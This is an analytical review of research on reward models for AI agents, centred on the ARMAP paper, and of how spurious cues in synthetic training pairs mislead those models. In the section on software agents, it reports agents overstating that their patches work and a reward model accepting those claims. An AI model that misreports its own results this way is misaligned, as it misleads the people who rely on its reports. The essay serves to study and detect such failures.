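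The baseline and best-of-N scores may also come from different sampling settings. The paper gives a temperature of 1 for the single-sampling baseline but doesn't state the temperature for best-of-N. If best-of-N used a lower temperature, its average attempt with Llama 70B might have scored closer to the greedy result of 57.2. The standard reward model's 57.3 would then also be close to the score expected from choosing an attempt at random. Different settings can't explain the differences between the reward models, though, if they all chose from attempts sampled the same way. The 13-point gap between the standard model and the LLaVA model is therefore stronger evidence than the gap between either one and the baseline.

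None of the scores come with error bars. On 100 Game of 24 puzzles, Llama 70B solved 24 with tree search, 19 with best-of-N and 6 with greedy decoding. The standard error for a score of 19 is about 4 points, so tree search's lead over best-of-N could easily be luck. Its lead over greedy decoding is much less likely to be luck.

Reflexion was less sensitive than best-of-N to a bad reward model. With the classification loss, Llama 70B scored 57.0 on seen tasks under Reflexion but 47.2 under best-of-N. This may be because, on ScienceWorld, Reflexion returns the first attempt when none passes the threshold, so a reward model that rarely gives a passing score would leave most results unchanged. Best-of-N uses every score to choose an attempt.

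### Alternatives to the trained reward model

The positive examples in the training data are demonstrations of completed tasks, so a developer could use them to train a policy directly. Chen and colleagues did this with VILA 3B, the base model for their reward models, and it scored 18.6 on seen ScienceWorld tasks. Phi, guided by the trained reward model, scored 20.0 with best-of-N and 28.3 with tree search. The researchers take this as evidence that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model.

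The comparison is uneven because Phi had a second model and a budget of ten trajectories, while the trained policy ran alone. The trained policy's score of 18.6 was still nearly twice Phi's greedy score, so the positives were useful for training a policy. A fairer test would give both policies the same search budget, or use the reward model to choose among the trained policy's attempts.

As another alternative, Chen and colleagues gave Llama 70B two examples and asked it for a score between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent must put a non-living object in a purple box. It selects a glass cup, but the command to move the cup fails, and the example gives a score of 0.75. With Phi as the policy, using the prompted model's scores gave results of 16.0 with best-of-N and 26.5 with tree search, compared with 20.0 and 28.3 using the trained reward model.

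The trained model is more than 20 times smaller than the prompted one, so matching it would already be useful. It is less clear that the trained model is better. Its lead with tree search is 1.8 points, which could fall within the margin of error. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which tests ways of sampling and selecting agent trajectories, reports error margins of 1.0 to 2.6 points for its best-of-15 scores on one benchmark. The example answer in the prompt also contains only a score, with no reasoning before it. A judge that listed the requirements and checked them one at a time would be harder to beat, though it would use more compute.

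The quality of the generator seemed to matter little. Chen and colleagues had four models generate ScienceWorld data, trained a reward model on each set, and used it to choose among Llama 8B's attempts:

| Generator of the training data | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model (single sampling) | 24.5 | 20.6 |
| No reward model (greedy) | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Llama 70B | 35.7 | 28.1 |
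| Llama 8B | 32.2 | 24.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.7 | 26.5 |
| Phi 3.8B | 34.7 | 26.9 |

Training on Phi's data gave results within about a point of training on Llama 70B's, although Phi is by far the weaker agent on these tasks. Chen and colleagues describe this as robustness. Hindsight relabelling could explain it, because a weak agent's trajectory can still be a correct positive example if the intent describes what the agent managed to do. But the results would look the same if the reward models had learned a simple rule that data from any of the four generators could teach, such as giving low scores to trajectories with error messages.

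Screenshots made little difference in WebShop. Adding them raised Llama 70B's best-of-N score from 61.6 to 62.0 and Mistral's from 51.3 to 54.4. The text of a page already includes the price and options, so a small effect is plausible. This result is weak evidence about environments where the agent sees only images.

### Adding other goals to the score

A developer can change what the search looks for without retraining anything. In WebShop, Chen and colleagues subtracted either the number of actions or the price of the product from the reward model's score, with Llama 70B as the policy:

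| Method | Actions | Price | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 4.7 | $102.20 | 62.0 |
| Best-of-N, fewer actions | 3.9 | $98.80 | 60.3 |
| Best-of-N, lower price | 5.0 | $65.50 | 57.5 |
| Tree search | 4.5 | $97.90 | 66.8 |
| Tree search, fewer actions | 4.0 | $102.10 | 65.5 |
| Tree search, lower price | 4.3 | $69.00 | 62.4 |

The agents took fewer steps or spent about a third less, but lost between 1.3 and 4.5 points. Training a reward model has a practical advantage over training a policy, which would need new training for each new preference.

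It is also unclear how much the reward model contributed to the price result, because the rule as printed subtracts the full price in dollars. Unless the reward model's scores differ by tens of points, or the price term was smaller than the formula suggests, a price difference of $20 would outweigh almost any difference in score. Best-of-N would then mostly choose the cheapest purchase. Yet it scored 57.5, compared with 52.0 for a single sample, and this 5.5-point gain is more than half of what the reward model achieved without the price term. Cheap products may do well because many WebShop requests set a price limit. Choosing the cheapest purchase without a reward model would be a useful baseline, but the paper doesn't include one.

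### Other environments and a stronger policy

The appendix adds two environments. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, such as putting a pan on a table. A reward model trained on about 1,600 generated pairs raised the success rate from 18% under greedy decoding to 30% with best-of-N on one set of tasks, and from 30% to 45% on another. In AgentClinic, which simulates medical decisions, the score rose from 14.0 to 44.3. This is the largest gain over greedy decoding in the paper, but Chen and colleagues give few details of the experiment, so the cause of the gain is hard to judge.

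They also tried GPT-4o as the policy in ALFWorld, with five attempts per task. This is the paper's only test with a policy that could already do most of the tasks:

| Method with GPT-4o | First task set | Second task set |
|---|---|---|
| Single sampling | 74% | 88% |
| Greedy | 82% | 90% |
| Best-of-5 | 84% | 95% |

On the first set, the reward model clearly beat a random choice among GPT-4o's attempts, by 10 points. The gain over greedy decoding is much weaker evidence that the reward model helps. All the ALFWorld scores for greedy decoding and best-of-N are multiples of 2% on the first set and 5% on the second, which suggests that the sets contain 50 and 20 tasks. If so, best-of-5 completed one more task than greedy decoding on each set.

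### Where the reward models failed

Chen and colleagues don't report how often their reward models overlooked a condition in the intent, the most common mistake. In one WebShop example, the reward model's choice meets the price and size conditions in the request but not the fluoride condition. This resembles the grey shoe bought for under $40, except that here the agent would have to open the product description on another page to check the condition.

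Other failures involved common sense or background knowledge. In one case, an agent had to buy a blackout shade in a particular colour and size but didn't get both right. The reward model favoured the right colour over the right size, although a shade of the wrong size is useless. One of the paper's examples of success involves a similar choice between colour and size, but there favouring the colour happened to be right. A reward model that always ranked colour above size would produce both results.

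One ScienceWorld task was to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. The reward model couldn't determine whether the agent had chosen correctly because it lacked information about how long dragonflies and chipmunks live. The premise that judging is easier than doing is weaker for tasks like this, where checking the answer takes the same knowledge as finding it. A reward model with 3 billion parameters may have less of that knowledge than the policy it scores.

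The reward models could also distinguish a correct attempt from a nearly correct one. In a Game of 24 example with the numbers 2, 3, 6 and 9, one attempt reached 24 through valid steps, but its final answer was 6 × (9 − 3), which leaves out the 2 and equals 36. The reward model scored a fully correct attempt higher. A single chosen example doesn't show how reliably the model makes such distinctions.

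Chen and colleagues propose two changes, neither of which they tested. One is to add training data with more detailed conditions. The other is to combine the trained reward model with a prompted language model that has broader knowledge and can adjust the scores. This second change might help with the animals, but it would bring back some of the cost that the small reward model was meant to avoid.

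### Measurements the paper leaves out

The paper doesn't report an audit of the generated labels or the reward model's accuracy on generated pairs held out of training. That accuracy would help explain the weak results with Llama 70B. Low accuracy would mean that the reward model hadn't learned the training task. High accuracy despite poor selection would suggest that it had, but that the generated pairs differ from the choices it has to make in use.

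The paper also doesn't report accuracy with the intent hidden, which a developer can measure by giving the reward model each pair of trajectories without the request. Accuracy should be about 50% if the trajectories alone don't show which one is the success. Accuracy well above that would mean that a model can fit much of the training data without comparing the trajectory with the request.

Other researchers could make some of these measurements, because Heaplax has shared the trained adapters for WebShop, ScienceWorld, the Game of 24 and ALFWorld in *ARMAP-RM-LoRA*, a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. But as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication, and no later paper appears to use the method as a baseline.

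Later work supports the more general idea of choosing among several attempts. *Agentic Monte Carlo*, whose policies include GPT-5.1, reports that best-of-15 did substantially better than a single attempt on WebShop. This result doesn't show whether a reward model trained on generated failures would be the best way to choose.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, argue that a developer may not need to train a reward model at all. Their method compares a policy after reinforcement learning, π, with an earlier version of the same model, π_ref. For an action a in state s, the score is

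A(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)),

where β is a positive constant from the training objective. The score is positive if reinforcement learning made the action more likely. Under idealised assumptions, including that training reached the best possible policy, they prove that this equals the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the policy's average action in that state. Combining the scores over a trajectory gives a number for best-of-N.

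Oh and colleagues tested their method with eight attempts per task on WebShop and three other benchmarks. They report that it chose better trajectories than existing reward models, including some trained for the specific task. However, for each task they picked the best way of combining the scores, which may have favoured their method. The method also requires the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to each token. A developer who rents a commercial model usually can't get these, whereas the reward models of Chen and colleagues need only the trajectory.

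## How spurious cues enter the data and the model

Chen and colleagues print three of *ARMAP*'s training pairs, and in two of them a reader can identify the failure without knowing the task. The ScienceWorld failure contains an error message and an attempt to connect a painting to the kitchen, which no sensible task would require. The goal of every Game of 24 puzzle is to make 24, so a reward model can reject the attempt that ends in 4 without checking the arithmetic or which four numbers the puzzle supplied.

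Even the WebShop pair, a near miss with no error message, contains a possible cue. The failing agent's last two thoughts both begin "I think I should click", while the successful agent writes "I should select it" and "I should click". One pair isn't enough to tell whether this difference runs through all the WebShop pairs, but if it does, a reward model could do well by looking for the words "I think".

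Other printed examples suggest that the trained models learned more than this. In two Game of 24 examples, the reward model rejects an attempt that claims to reach 24. One, (((8 − 5) − 8) × 2) + 8, equals −2 and uses 8 three times when the puzzle supplies it once. The other, 6 × (9 − 3), leaves out a number. A model that relied only on the claimed result would have had no basis for preferring the correct attempts. One of the correct attempts includes a dead end marked "not 24, not valid", so the reward model didn't simply penalise every admission of error.

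More simply, a model could reject both wrong answers by counting, because a correct answer contains four numbers and the rejected ones contain five and three. The printed ScienceWorld choice is just as ambiguous. The task is to put a non-living thing in an orange box. The selected attempt ends with the agent moving a battery to the box, and the rejected one ends with it examining a pillow. A model could make this choice by comparing each attempt with the intent or by scoring longer trajectories higher. Chen and colleagues chose all of these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common the cues are or how much the trained models rely on them.

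### How a cue can decide every comparison

Even if a reward model learns to check the task, a spurious cue can still determine all its decisions. Suppose the model can detect two features. One is a rough check of the task, such as whether the colour on the order page matches the request. Because the model reads pages imperfectly, this check favours the success in 80% of training pairs and the failure in the other 20%. The other feature is the number of error messages, which favours the success in 95% of pairs because the failure has more of them. Assume the two features are wrong independently of each other.

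Let s be +1 when the task check favours the success and −1 when it favours the failure, and define u in the same way for the error cue. The gap between the two scores is then d = a·s + b·u, and training chooses the weights a and b. A trajectory that the task check favours is four times as likely to be the success as the failure (0.80 / 0.20). One that the error cue favours is 19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.05). Odds from independent evidence multiply, so their logarithms add. The pairwise loss is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the odds, which gives

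a = ln 4 = 1.39 and b = ln 19 = 2.94.

The features can combine in four ways:

| Task check favours | Error cue favours | Share of training pairs | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 76% | 4.33 |
| Failure | Success | 19% | 1.56 |
| Success | Failure | 4% | −1.56 |
| Failure | Failure | 1% | −4.33 |

When the features disagree, the error cue determines which member of a pair scores higher because its weight is larger. The task check changes only the size of the gap between the scores. The model is right on 95% of held-out synthetic pairs, the same accuracy as a model that uses only error messages.

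Now suppose that error messages don't predict success or failure in real use, because good agents also mistype commands and then recover. If one trajectory in every pair has more error messages, and that trajectory is the successful one half of the time, the reward model's accuracy is 50%. A model that used only the task check would be right 80% of the time.

The loss is smaller if many real pairs contain no error messages, because the model then relies on the task check. If the cue appears in 30% of real pairs, and accuracy is 50% on those and 80% on the rest, overall accuracy is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80% = 71%. The loss is larger if successes tend to contain more error messages than failures, which may happen because persistent agents both succeed more often and run into more errors. If the success had more error messages in 60% of pairs, a model that followed the cue would be right only 40%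 of the time. This is one way a reward model could pick worse attempts than random selection would, as the LLaVA-based model seemed to do with Llama 70B.

More data from the same generator wouldn't help, because these weights are the best fit even with unlimited data. The task check gets the larger weight only if it becomes more reliable than the cue in the training pairs. Pairs with no true difference make this harder by increasing the cue's weight. The numbers are only an illustration, since a real network has far more than two features and may learn some of them faster than others. But they show why high accuracy on held-out synthetic pairs is weak evidence that a reward model checks the task.

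### Which cues each kind of pair allows

The way a developer builds the pairs determines which cues a reward model can use. Suppose the score is a sum of three parts:

R(x, h) = f(x) + g(h) + m(x, h),

where f depends only on the intent, g only on the trajectory, and m on how the two fit together. In *ARMAP*, the success and the failure share an intent, so the gap between their scores is

R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻) = g(h⁺) − g(h⁻) + m(x, h⁺) − m(x, h⁻).

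When the model compares two trajectories for the same intent x, any part of the reward that depends only on the intent, f(x), cancels. Features of the intent alone, such as its length or number of conditions, therefore can't help the model order the pair. But the model can still use any difference between the trajectories, including error messages, length and the agent's tone.

In counterfactual relabelling, the pair shares a trajectory and has a true intent x⁺ and a false one x⁻. The gap is then

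R(x⁺, h) − R(x⁻, h) = f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) + m(x⁺, h) − m(x⁻, h).

Here the g(h) terms cancel, so a model can't use error messages or length to tell which side of a pair is preferred, but it can use the wording of the intents. Ding's preference pairs have this structure, so they could teach a model to give low scores to requests with many conditions.

Lee et al. and Song et al. label examples one at a time instead of in pairs, so spurious cues don't cancel exactly. Pairing each trajectory with both a true and a false intent still gives some protection, but combining this with other methods weakens it. For example, Lee et al.'s clipped videos keep the instruction but change the footage, so cues in the footage can again help the model predict the label.

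Cancellation also doesn't ensure that the remaining part, m, reflects whether the task was done properly, since m can also reflect shared wording. The WebShop intent asks for "bluetooth radio speaker units", and the right product's title contains the phrase "Bluetooth Radio Speaker Unit", while the wrong product's title has the same words scattered about. A model could rank this pair correctly by matching phrases, without comparing the power ratings. Hindsight relabelling probably strengthens this cue, because the generator writes the intent from the successful trajectory and is likely to reuse its words, whereas a real user writes the request before any trajectory exists.

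A reward model can also rely on the shallow cue of whether an attempt matches the instruction's general topic. Some of the failures in *PROGRM* pair the instruction for one task with the trajectory of another, and a model can reject most of these by noticing that the agent opened the wrong article. The team later found agents giving an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up. Two of the three reward models sometimes gave these attempts high scores, and the team suspects that these models misled the agents during training. The reward models had also trained on real failures, so the mismatched instructions may not have caused the high scores, but such easy examples don't teach a model to distinguish a thumbs-up from a thumbs-down.

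### Cues in agent data

The cues below differ in their source and in how much evidence supports them. A measured difference in the data doesn't show that a reward model uses it.

| Cue | How it gets into the data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | A generator writes commands that the environment doesn't accept | One printed example, frequency unknown |
| Length | Stuck agents run on, while a program that cuts successes short makes brief failures | Measured in one agent dataset, effect on the model untested |
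| Truncated endings | A program removes the steps that finish the task | Plausible |
| Abrupt changes of topic | A program inserts steps from another task | Plausible |
| The generator's phrasing | A language model has habits when it writes something false | Measured for generated sentences, plausible for agents |
| Data source | Successes and failures come from different people, agents or software | Measured for generated images, plausible for agents |
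| The agent's stated confidence | Agents announce that they have finished, whether or not they have | Some direct evidence from software agents |

It can be hard to say whether a cue such as trajectory length is spurious. In *PROGRM*'s data, failures average 27 steps and successes 14. Agents that can't find what they need tend to wander, so a long trajectory is some evidence of failure. But length alone doesn't determine whether the agent bought the right shoe, and a reward model that relied on it would mark down an agent that compared six shoes carefully. Truncating successes to create failures introduces the opposite cue, because the failures are shorter than the successes they came from.

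Truncated endings could teach a reward model that finishing is the same as succeeding. If none of the failures includes the final click on "buy now", the model can separate them from the successes by checking for that click. It would then accept a purchase of the wrong item, such as the grey shoe. The rule would still catch many failures by a weak policy that often ends without buying anything, so a developer might not notice the flaw until the policy improved.

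Steps inserted from a different task, as in Xiao and colleagues' data, also stand out because they don't follow from the steps before them. Real agents make mistakes that follow from what they were doing, such as choosing the neighbouring colour on the same page. A model trained on inserted steps could learn to detect abrupt changes of task.

Generated successes can also carry spurious cues. *PROGRM* creates extra successes by adding or removing actions that have no effect, such as scrolling down and then back up. If this padding is more common in these successes than in the failures, pointless scrolling becomes a sign of success. That would be a bad cue for the reward model to learn, because *PROGRM* lists useless repetition as one of the two typical ways its agents fail. The dataset also contains real failures with repeated actions, which may offset the effect, but the paper doesn't report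 a test of this.

When a developer combines collections, the source of a trajectory can predict its label. For some *PROGRM* tasks, the agents never succeeded, and the team recorded a successful trajectory by hand. A model could identify that success by recognising a person's more direct route. In Song and colleagues' data, failures are more common among the OSWorld attempts than in the other two collections. A reward model that recognised the OSWorld desktop could predict failure for every OSWorld attempt and be right about two thirds of the time.

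### Sentences that give away their labels

Researchers have studied cues in wording most thoroughly in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowd workers had built both by reading a sentence, the premise, and writing three hypotheses about it: one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true, and one definitely false. The three hypotheses share a premise, just as two intents share a trajectory in counterfactual relabelling, so a spurious cue to the label can come only from the wording of the hypothesis.

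Using only the hypothesis, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs predicted the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

The cues came from the writers' habits. They contradicted a premise by using words such as "nobody" and "never", or by describing someone sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. They often added a reason or purpose when writing something that might be true, so these sentences tended to be longer. They replaced specific words with general ones when writing something true, such as "dog" with "animal". Some habits may have come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence about two dogs in a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of a true hypothesis.

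Gururangan and colleagues then tested three strong models that read both sentences. They split the test set into easy examples, which the simple classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. On SNLI, the best model was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. The other two models showed similar drops. The drop may overstate how much the models depended on cues, because on many hard examples the cues point to a wrong label instead of being absent. The score of 72.7% on the hard examples suggests that the best model had also learned much of the real task.

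Removing the easy examples can create a new spurious cue. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word appears only in the other two categories and becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing cues across the categories instead.

Later work tried to change either the training or the data. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) trained an extra classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and adjusted how the main model encoded the hypothesis to make that guess harder. *HypoNLI* (2020) noted that several rounds of annotation could produce cleaner data but would take more time and money, and tried leaving out some examples instead. SNLI still contains these cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only the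 hypothesis had an average confidence of 0.84 on contradictions, with "not" and "nobody" among its main clues. Giving less weight to examples with strong cues raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. One would expect a small gain, because the test set has the same cues and a model that stops using them can no longer benefit from them.

### Language models as writers

Language models leave stronger cues than crowd workers do. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They checked the labels of 300 sentence pairs from each source by hand, and then trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone:

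| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels that the researchers agreed with | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |

GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and also the most obvious cues. Checking labels, as Ding's annotators did and as Song and colleagues did for their generated mismatches, doesn't detect these cues, because every label can be correct even when the wording reveals it.

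The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if the three labels are equally common. Swimming rules out most other activities, so the phrase contradicts almost any premise. A generator that writes false intents for a shopping agent could repeat itself in a similar way, such as by always changing the colour or always asking for a leather shoe.

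Many of the telltale words also appear in the prompt. *ARMAP*'s prompt for generating failures includes a detour to the kitchen. If Llama 70B copied it, such trips could become a sign of failure in the ScienceWorld data. Chen and colleagues don't report word or action counts that would show whether this happened.

The cues also carried over from one writer to another. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's, but only 72% of the crowd workers' own. One trained on Llama 2's correctly labeled 81% of GPT-4's. A reward model may therefore score well on data from a different generator because it relies on the same cues.

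### Captions that don't need the picture

Tests of image understanding had the same flaw. They show a model a picture and ask it to choose between the correct caption and a wrong one that differs only in detail, for example "a girl in white facing a man in black" and "a girl in black facing a man in white". *SugarCrepe* (2023) examined existing benchmarks of this kind and showed that a blind model, which never receives the picture, could choose the correct captions on all of them. Across these benchmarks, the blind model beat a wide range of models that did receive the picture.

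One of these benchmarks, CREPE, used simple rules to produce its incorrect captions. *BiVLC* (2024) explains that these captions were often nonsensical or ungrammatical, so a language model could reject them as bad English. The agent equivalent is a trajectory that a program has cut up and rearranged. *SugarCrepe* replaced the rules with a language model that wrote more natural captions, and added automatic filtering and human checks. It then retested 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, and concluded that they still had trouble with how the parts of a scene fit together.

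The new benchmark, *SugarCrepe*, also had spurious cues. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) found that text-only models still matched CLIP on several benchmarks, because the wrong captions differed from the correct ones in length or in how probable a language model found them. *SugarCrepe* had used particular grammar and common-sense models as filters, but other models could still exploit differences between its captions. The paper also found that when an image generator had made a benchmark's wrong pictures, they were easy to tell apart from the real ones. An *ARMAP* failure could be distinguishable from a genuine run in the same way if the generator wrote its observations.

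*BiVLC* added pictures that match *SugarCrepe*'s wrong captions, so each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other. A model therefore can't judge both pairings from the caption or the picture alone. A spurious cue can still remain if a generator makes both the wrong caption and its matching picture, because a model could pair natural captions with photographs and odd captions with artificial images. A developer who crossed real and generated intents with real and generated trajectories would face the same problem.

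### What software agents say about their own work

Real failures with reliable labels can also contain cues. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for agents that fix software bugs. The model reads the bug report, the agent's trajectory and the agent's final change to the code (the patch), and predicts whether the patch is correct. Its training data consisted of 5,700 attempts by two agents. Half of the attempts were successful, and none of the failures were written by a generator.

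Jain and colleagues' reward model was 71.8% accurate when trained to read both the patch and the trajectory, but 68.0% accurate when trained to read only the patch, even though the patch alone determines whether a bug is fixed. When the model was used to select among 26 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, removing the trajectory lowered the share of bugs fixed from 42.8% to 37.6%. A single attempt fixed 34.4%, and selecting a correct patch whenever one existed would have fixed 64.4%. The full model therefore achieved about 28% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, and the patch-only model about 11%.

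Jain and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies heavily on features of the trajectory such as the agent's written thoughts. The drop does show that the trajectory helps, but not necessarily through spurious cues, because a trajectory also contains the results of tests that the agent ran, which are real evidence about the patch. Another version of the reward model, apparently trained without the agent's thoughts, was right 68.8% of the time and chose a correct patch for 41.4% of the bugs. If it was trained that way, removing the thoughts lowered the share of bugs with a correct patch chosen by only 1.4 points, or seven of the benchmark's 500 bugs, which could be chance. Most of the trajectory's value for choosing patches would then have come from the agent's actions and their results.

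The evidence that confident language misled the reward model comes from individual cases. In one, the model accepted an incorrect patch to SymPy, a mathematics library. Jain and colleagues looked for the passages that received the most attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) when the model predicted success. One was a summary in which the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue, handled edge cases and kept the code compatible with older versions. The other began "Great! The fix works." A reward model shouldn't accept such statements without evidence. But high attention doesn't prove that a passage changed the prediction. Showing that would require a test such as masking the passage and scoring the attempt again.

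*ARMAP*'s WebShop failure would be a better example for training a reward model to judge claims of success. The agent claims that its speaker meets the 6-watt requirement, although the page lists the speaker at 20 watts. The agent in the successful attempt makes a similar claim, so a reward model can't rank the two attempts by checking which agent claims a match. If most successful agents in the training data announced success and most failing ones did not, the claim itself would become a cue.

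Jain and colleagues reduced the problem by adding evidence that doesn't depend on what the agent writes. They trained another agent to write tests and ran every patch against them. Selecting patches with the tests alone gave a correct one for 43.7% of the bugs, about as many as with the reward model. Using the reward model to pick a shortlist and the tests to rank it raised the figure to 51.0%. But for a small share of the bugs, up to 10% of the generated tests passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one.

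## Detecting spurious cues and removing them

A reward model that relies on a spurious cue can still score well on held-out synthetic pairs, because those pairs contain the same cue as the training pairs. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to judge answers to questions about pictures, using good answers with false details inserted as the failures. The model picked the better answer every time on held-out examples from the same dataset, but on a dataset in which people had corrected a model's answers, it was right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

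A developer who has only synthetic pairs can still look for cues by hiding part of the input or changing it.

### Hiding part of the input

The developer can hide the intent in pairs that share one, such as *ARMAP*'s, by removing the request and training a new reward model on the trajectories alone. Its held-out accuracy should be about 50% if the trajectories don't give away the label. Some of any excess may be legitimate, since a run that ends without a purchase fails any request to buy something. But pairs that can be labelled without the request can't teach a model to check whether a shoe is the colour the user asked for. With 200 held-out pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%, so small departures from 50% may be chance.

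The request also has to disappear from the trajectory itself, including WebShop's pages and the agent's thoughts.

A quicker version removes the intent from the input of a reward model that has already been trained with it. This shows which cues that model uses, whereas retraining shows which cues any model could learn from the data. If accuracy barely falls, the model can rank those pairs without the intent. A large drop is hard to interpret, because the model was never trained on empty intents and may respond to them erratically.

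A developer can test whether the wording of the intent reveals the label by training a model on intents and labels only, without the trajectories. Gururangan and colleagues studied sentence datasets in which the hypothesis alone revealed the label in the same way. The test suits counterfactual relabelling, where a generator writes the false intents. It can't find anything in *ARMAP*'s pairs, because both members of a pair share an intent. If each example has its own label, the baseline accuracy is the share of the more common label. For example, when 60% of the examples are failures, a model that always predicts failure is right 60% of the time.

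Both tests can detect a cue without identifying it. To identify it, the developer can count simple features of each trajectory, such as steps, error messages and words of reasoning, and fit a logistic regression classifier to the differences within each pair. Features with large weights are possible cues. The developer can also split the held-out pairs by whether the classifier orders them correctly. A reward model that checks the task should be about equally accurate on both groups. In the earlier illustration, where error messages favoured the success in 95% of pairs, the reward model would get every pair in the larger group right and every pair in the smaller group wrong. If the classifier finds nothing, the data may still contain a cue that was not counted.

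### Changing the input

Swapping intents between pairs avoids the problem of an empty intent. The developer scores the two shoe purchases against a request from another pair, such as "buy a desk lamp". Neither purchase matches, so most of the remaining gap comes from g(h), the part of the score that depends only on the trajectory. If the gap was 3.0 with the right intent and is still 2.5 with the lamp, most of the preference did not depend on the request. A gap near zero would suggest that the preference depended on the intent. The choice of borrowed request matters because one such as "buy a grey canvas shoe under $40" would turn the former failure into the success, and a sound reward model should then reverse its preference.

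To test a suspected cue, the developer can edit one irrelevant feature of a trajectory, such as by deleting the words "I think" or adding a mistyped command that the agent then corrects, and score the trajectory again. The developer should run any edited actions in the environment so that the pages after them are genuine. The score should hardly change. If adding one corrected typing error lowers a successful purchase's score by 2 points, and successes normally score only 3 points higher than failures, the reward model gives error messages far too much weight.

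A developer can test whether a reward model uses a decisive fact by editing only that fact. Suppose the request was for a blue shoe and the agent bought one. The developer changes "blue" to "grey" wherever it describes the purchased shoe. The score should fall about as far as it would for a real failure, and if it doesn't, the model isn't using the colour. But a fall doesn't prove that the model compared the colour with the request. The edit may have left a contradiction, such as a photograph of a blue shoe, and the model may have learned that contradictions mark generated failures. As a control, the developer also changes the request to a grey shoe. The edited trajectory now fulfils the request, so if the score stays low, the model is reacting to the edit itself.

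### Reward models that ignored the picture

Li and colleagues applied several of these tests to reward models built from InternVL2-8B, an open model that takes pictures and text. Each comparison has a picture, a question and two answers. The picture has the same role as the intent in *ARMAP*'s pairs, because both answers share it and a judge should check each answer against it. GPT-4V, a commercial model, rated the answers in one dataset, VLFeedback. POVID consists of good answers and copies with false details, and in RLHF-V people corrected a model's errors. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model got right:

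| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on held-out comparisons from the training dataset and 68.1% on the other two datasets. VLFeedback transferred best. Its size doesn't explain this, because cutting it from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by only half a point.

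Removing the pictures barely lowered the reward models' scores on familiar data. Models trained and tested without pictures lost an average of 1.2 points on their own dataset, while those trained with pictures but tested without them lost 2.8 points.

Li and colleagues then used text-only models to divide the unfamiliar test sets as described above. On average, the ordinary reward models were 39.5 points less accurate on comparisons that the text-only models got wrong than on those they got right. Some comparisons are probably mislabelled or hard for any model, which would account for part of the gap, but the gap is still consistent with the results with hidden pictures.

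Length was one cue. The preferred answer was longer in 31.5% of POVID's comparisons and 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a length preference learned from one dataset would often select the wrong answer in the other. But length wasn't the main cue, because text-only models remained highly accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths in the test sets. In POVID, the inserted falsehoods often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a model could reject any answer with irrelevant description. A generator that makes an agent fail by adding unnecessary steps could leave a similar cue.

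Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each comparison by

w = L_text / (L_main + L_text),

where L_text and L_main are the two models' losses on that comparison. The weight is high when text alone gives the wrong answer. The agent equivalent of the text-only model would read trajectories without intents. Suppose it has learned the error-message cue from the earlier illustration, so its loss is 0.05 on the 95% of pairs where the cue is right and 3.0 on the other 5%. If the main model still gives both trajectories the same score, its loss is 0.69, and the weights are 0.07 and 0.81. In the reweighted data, the cue favours the success only 62% of the time, so it is now less reliable than the 80% task check. The weights change as training continues. The method also depends on having some pairs where the cue fails, because otherwise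 there is nothing to weight up.

Reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% but lowered it on familiar data from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

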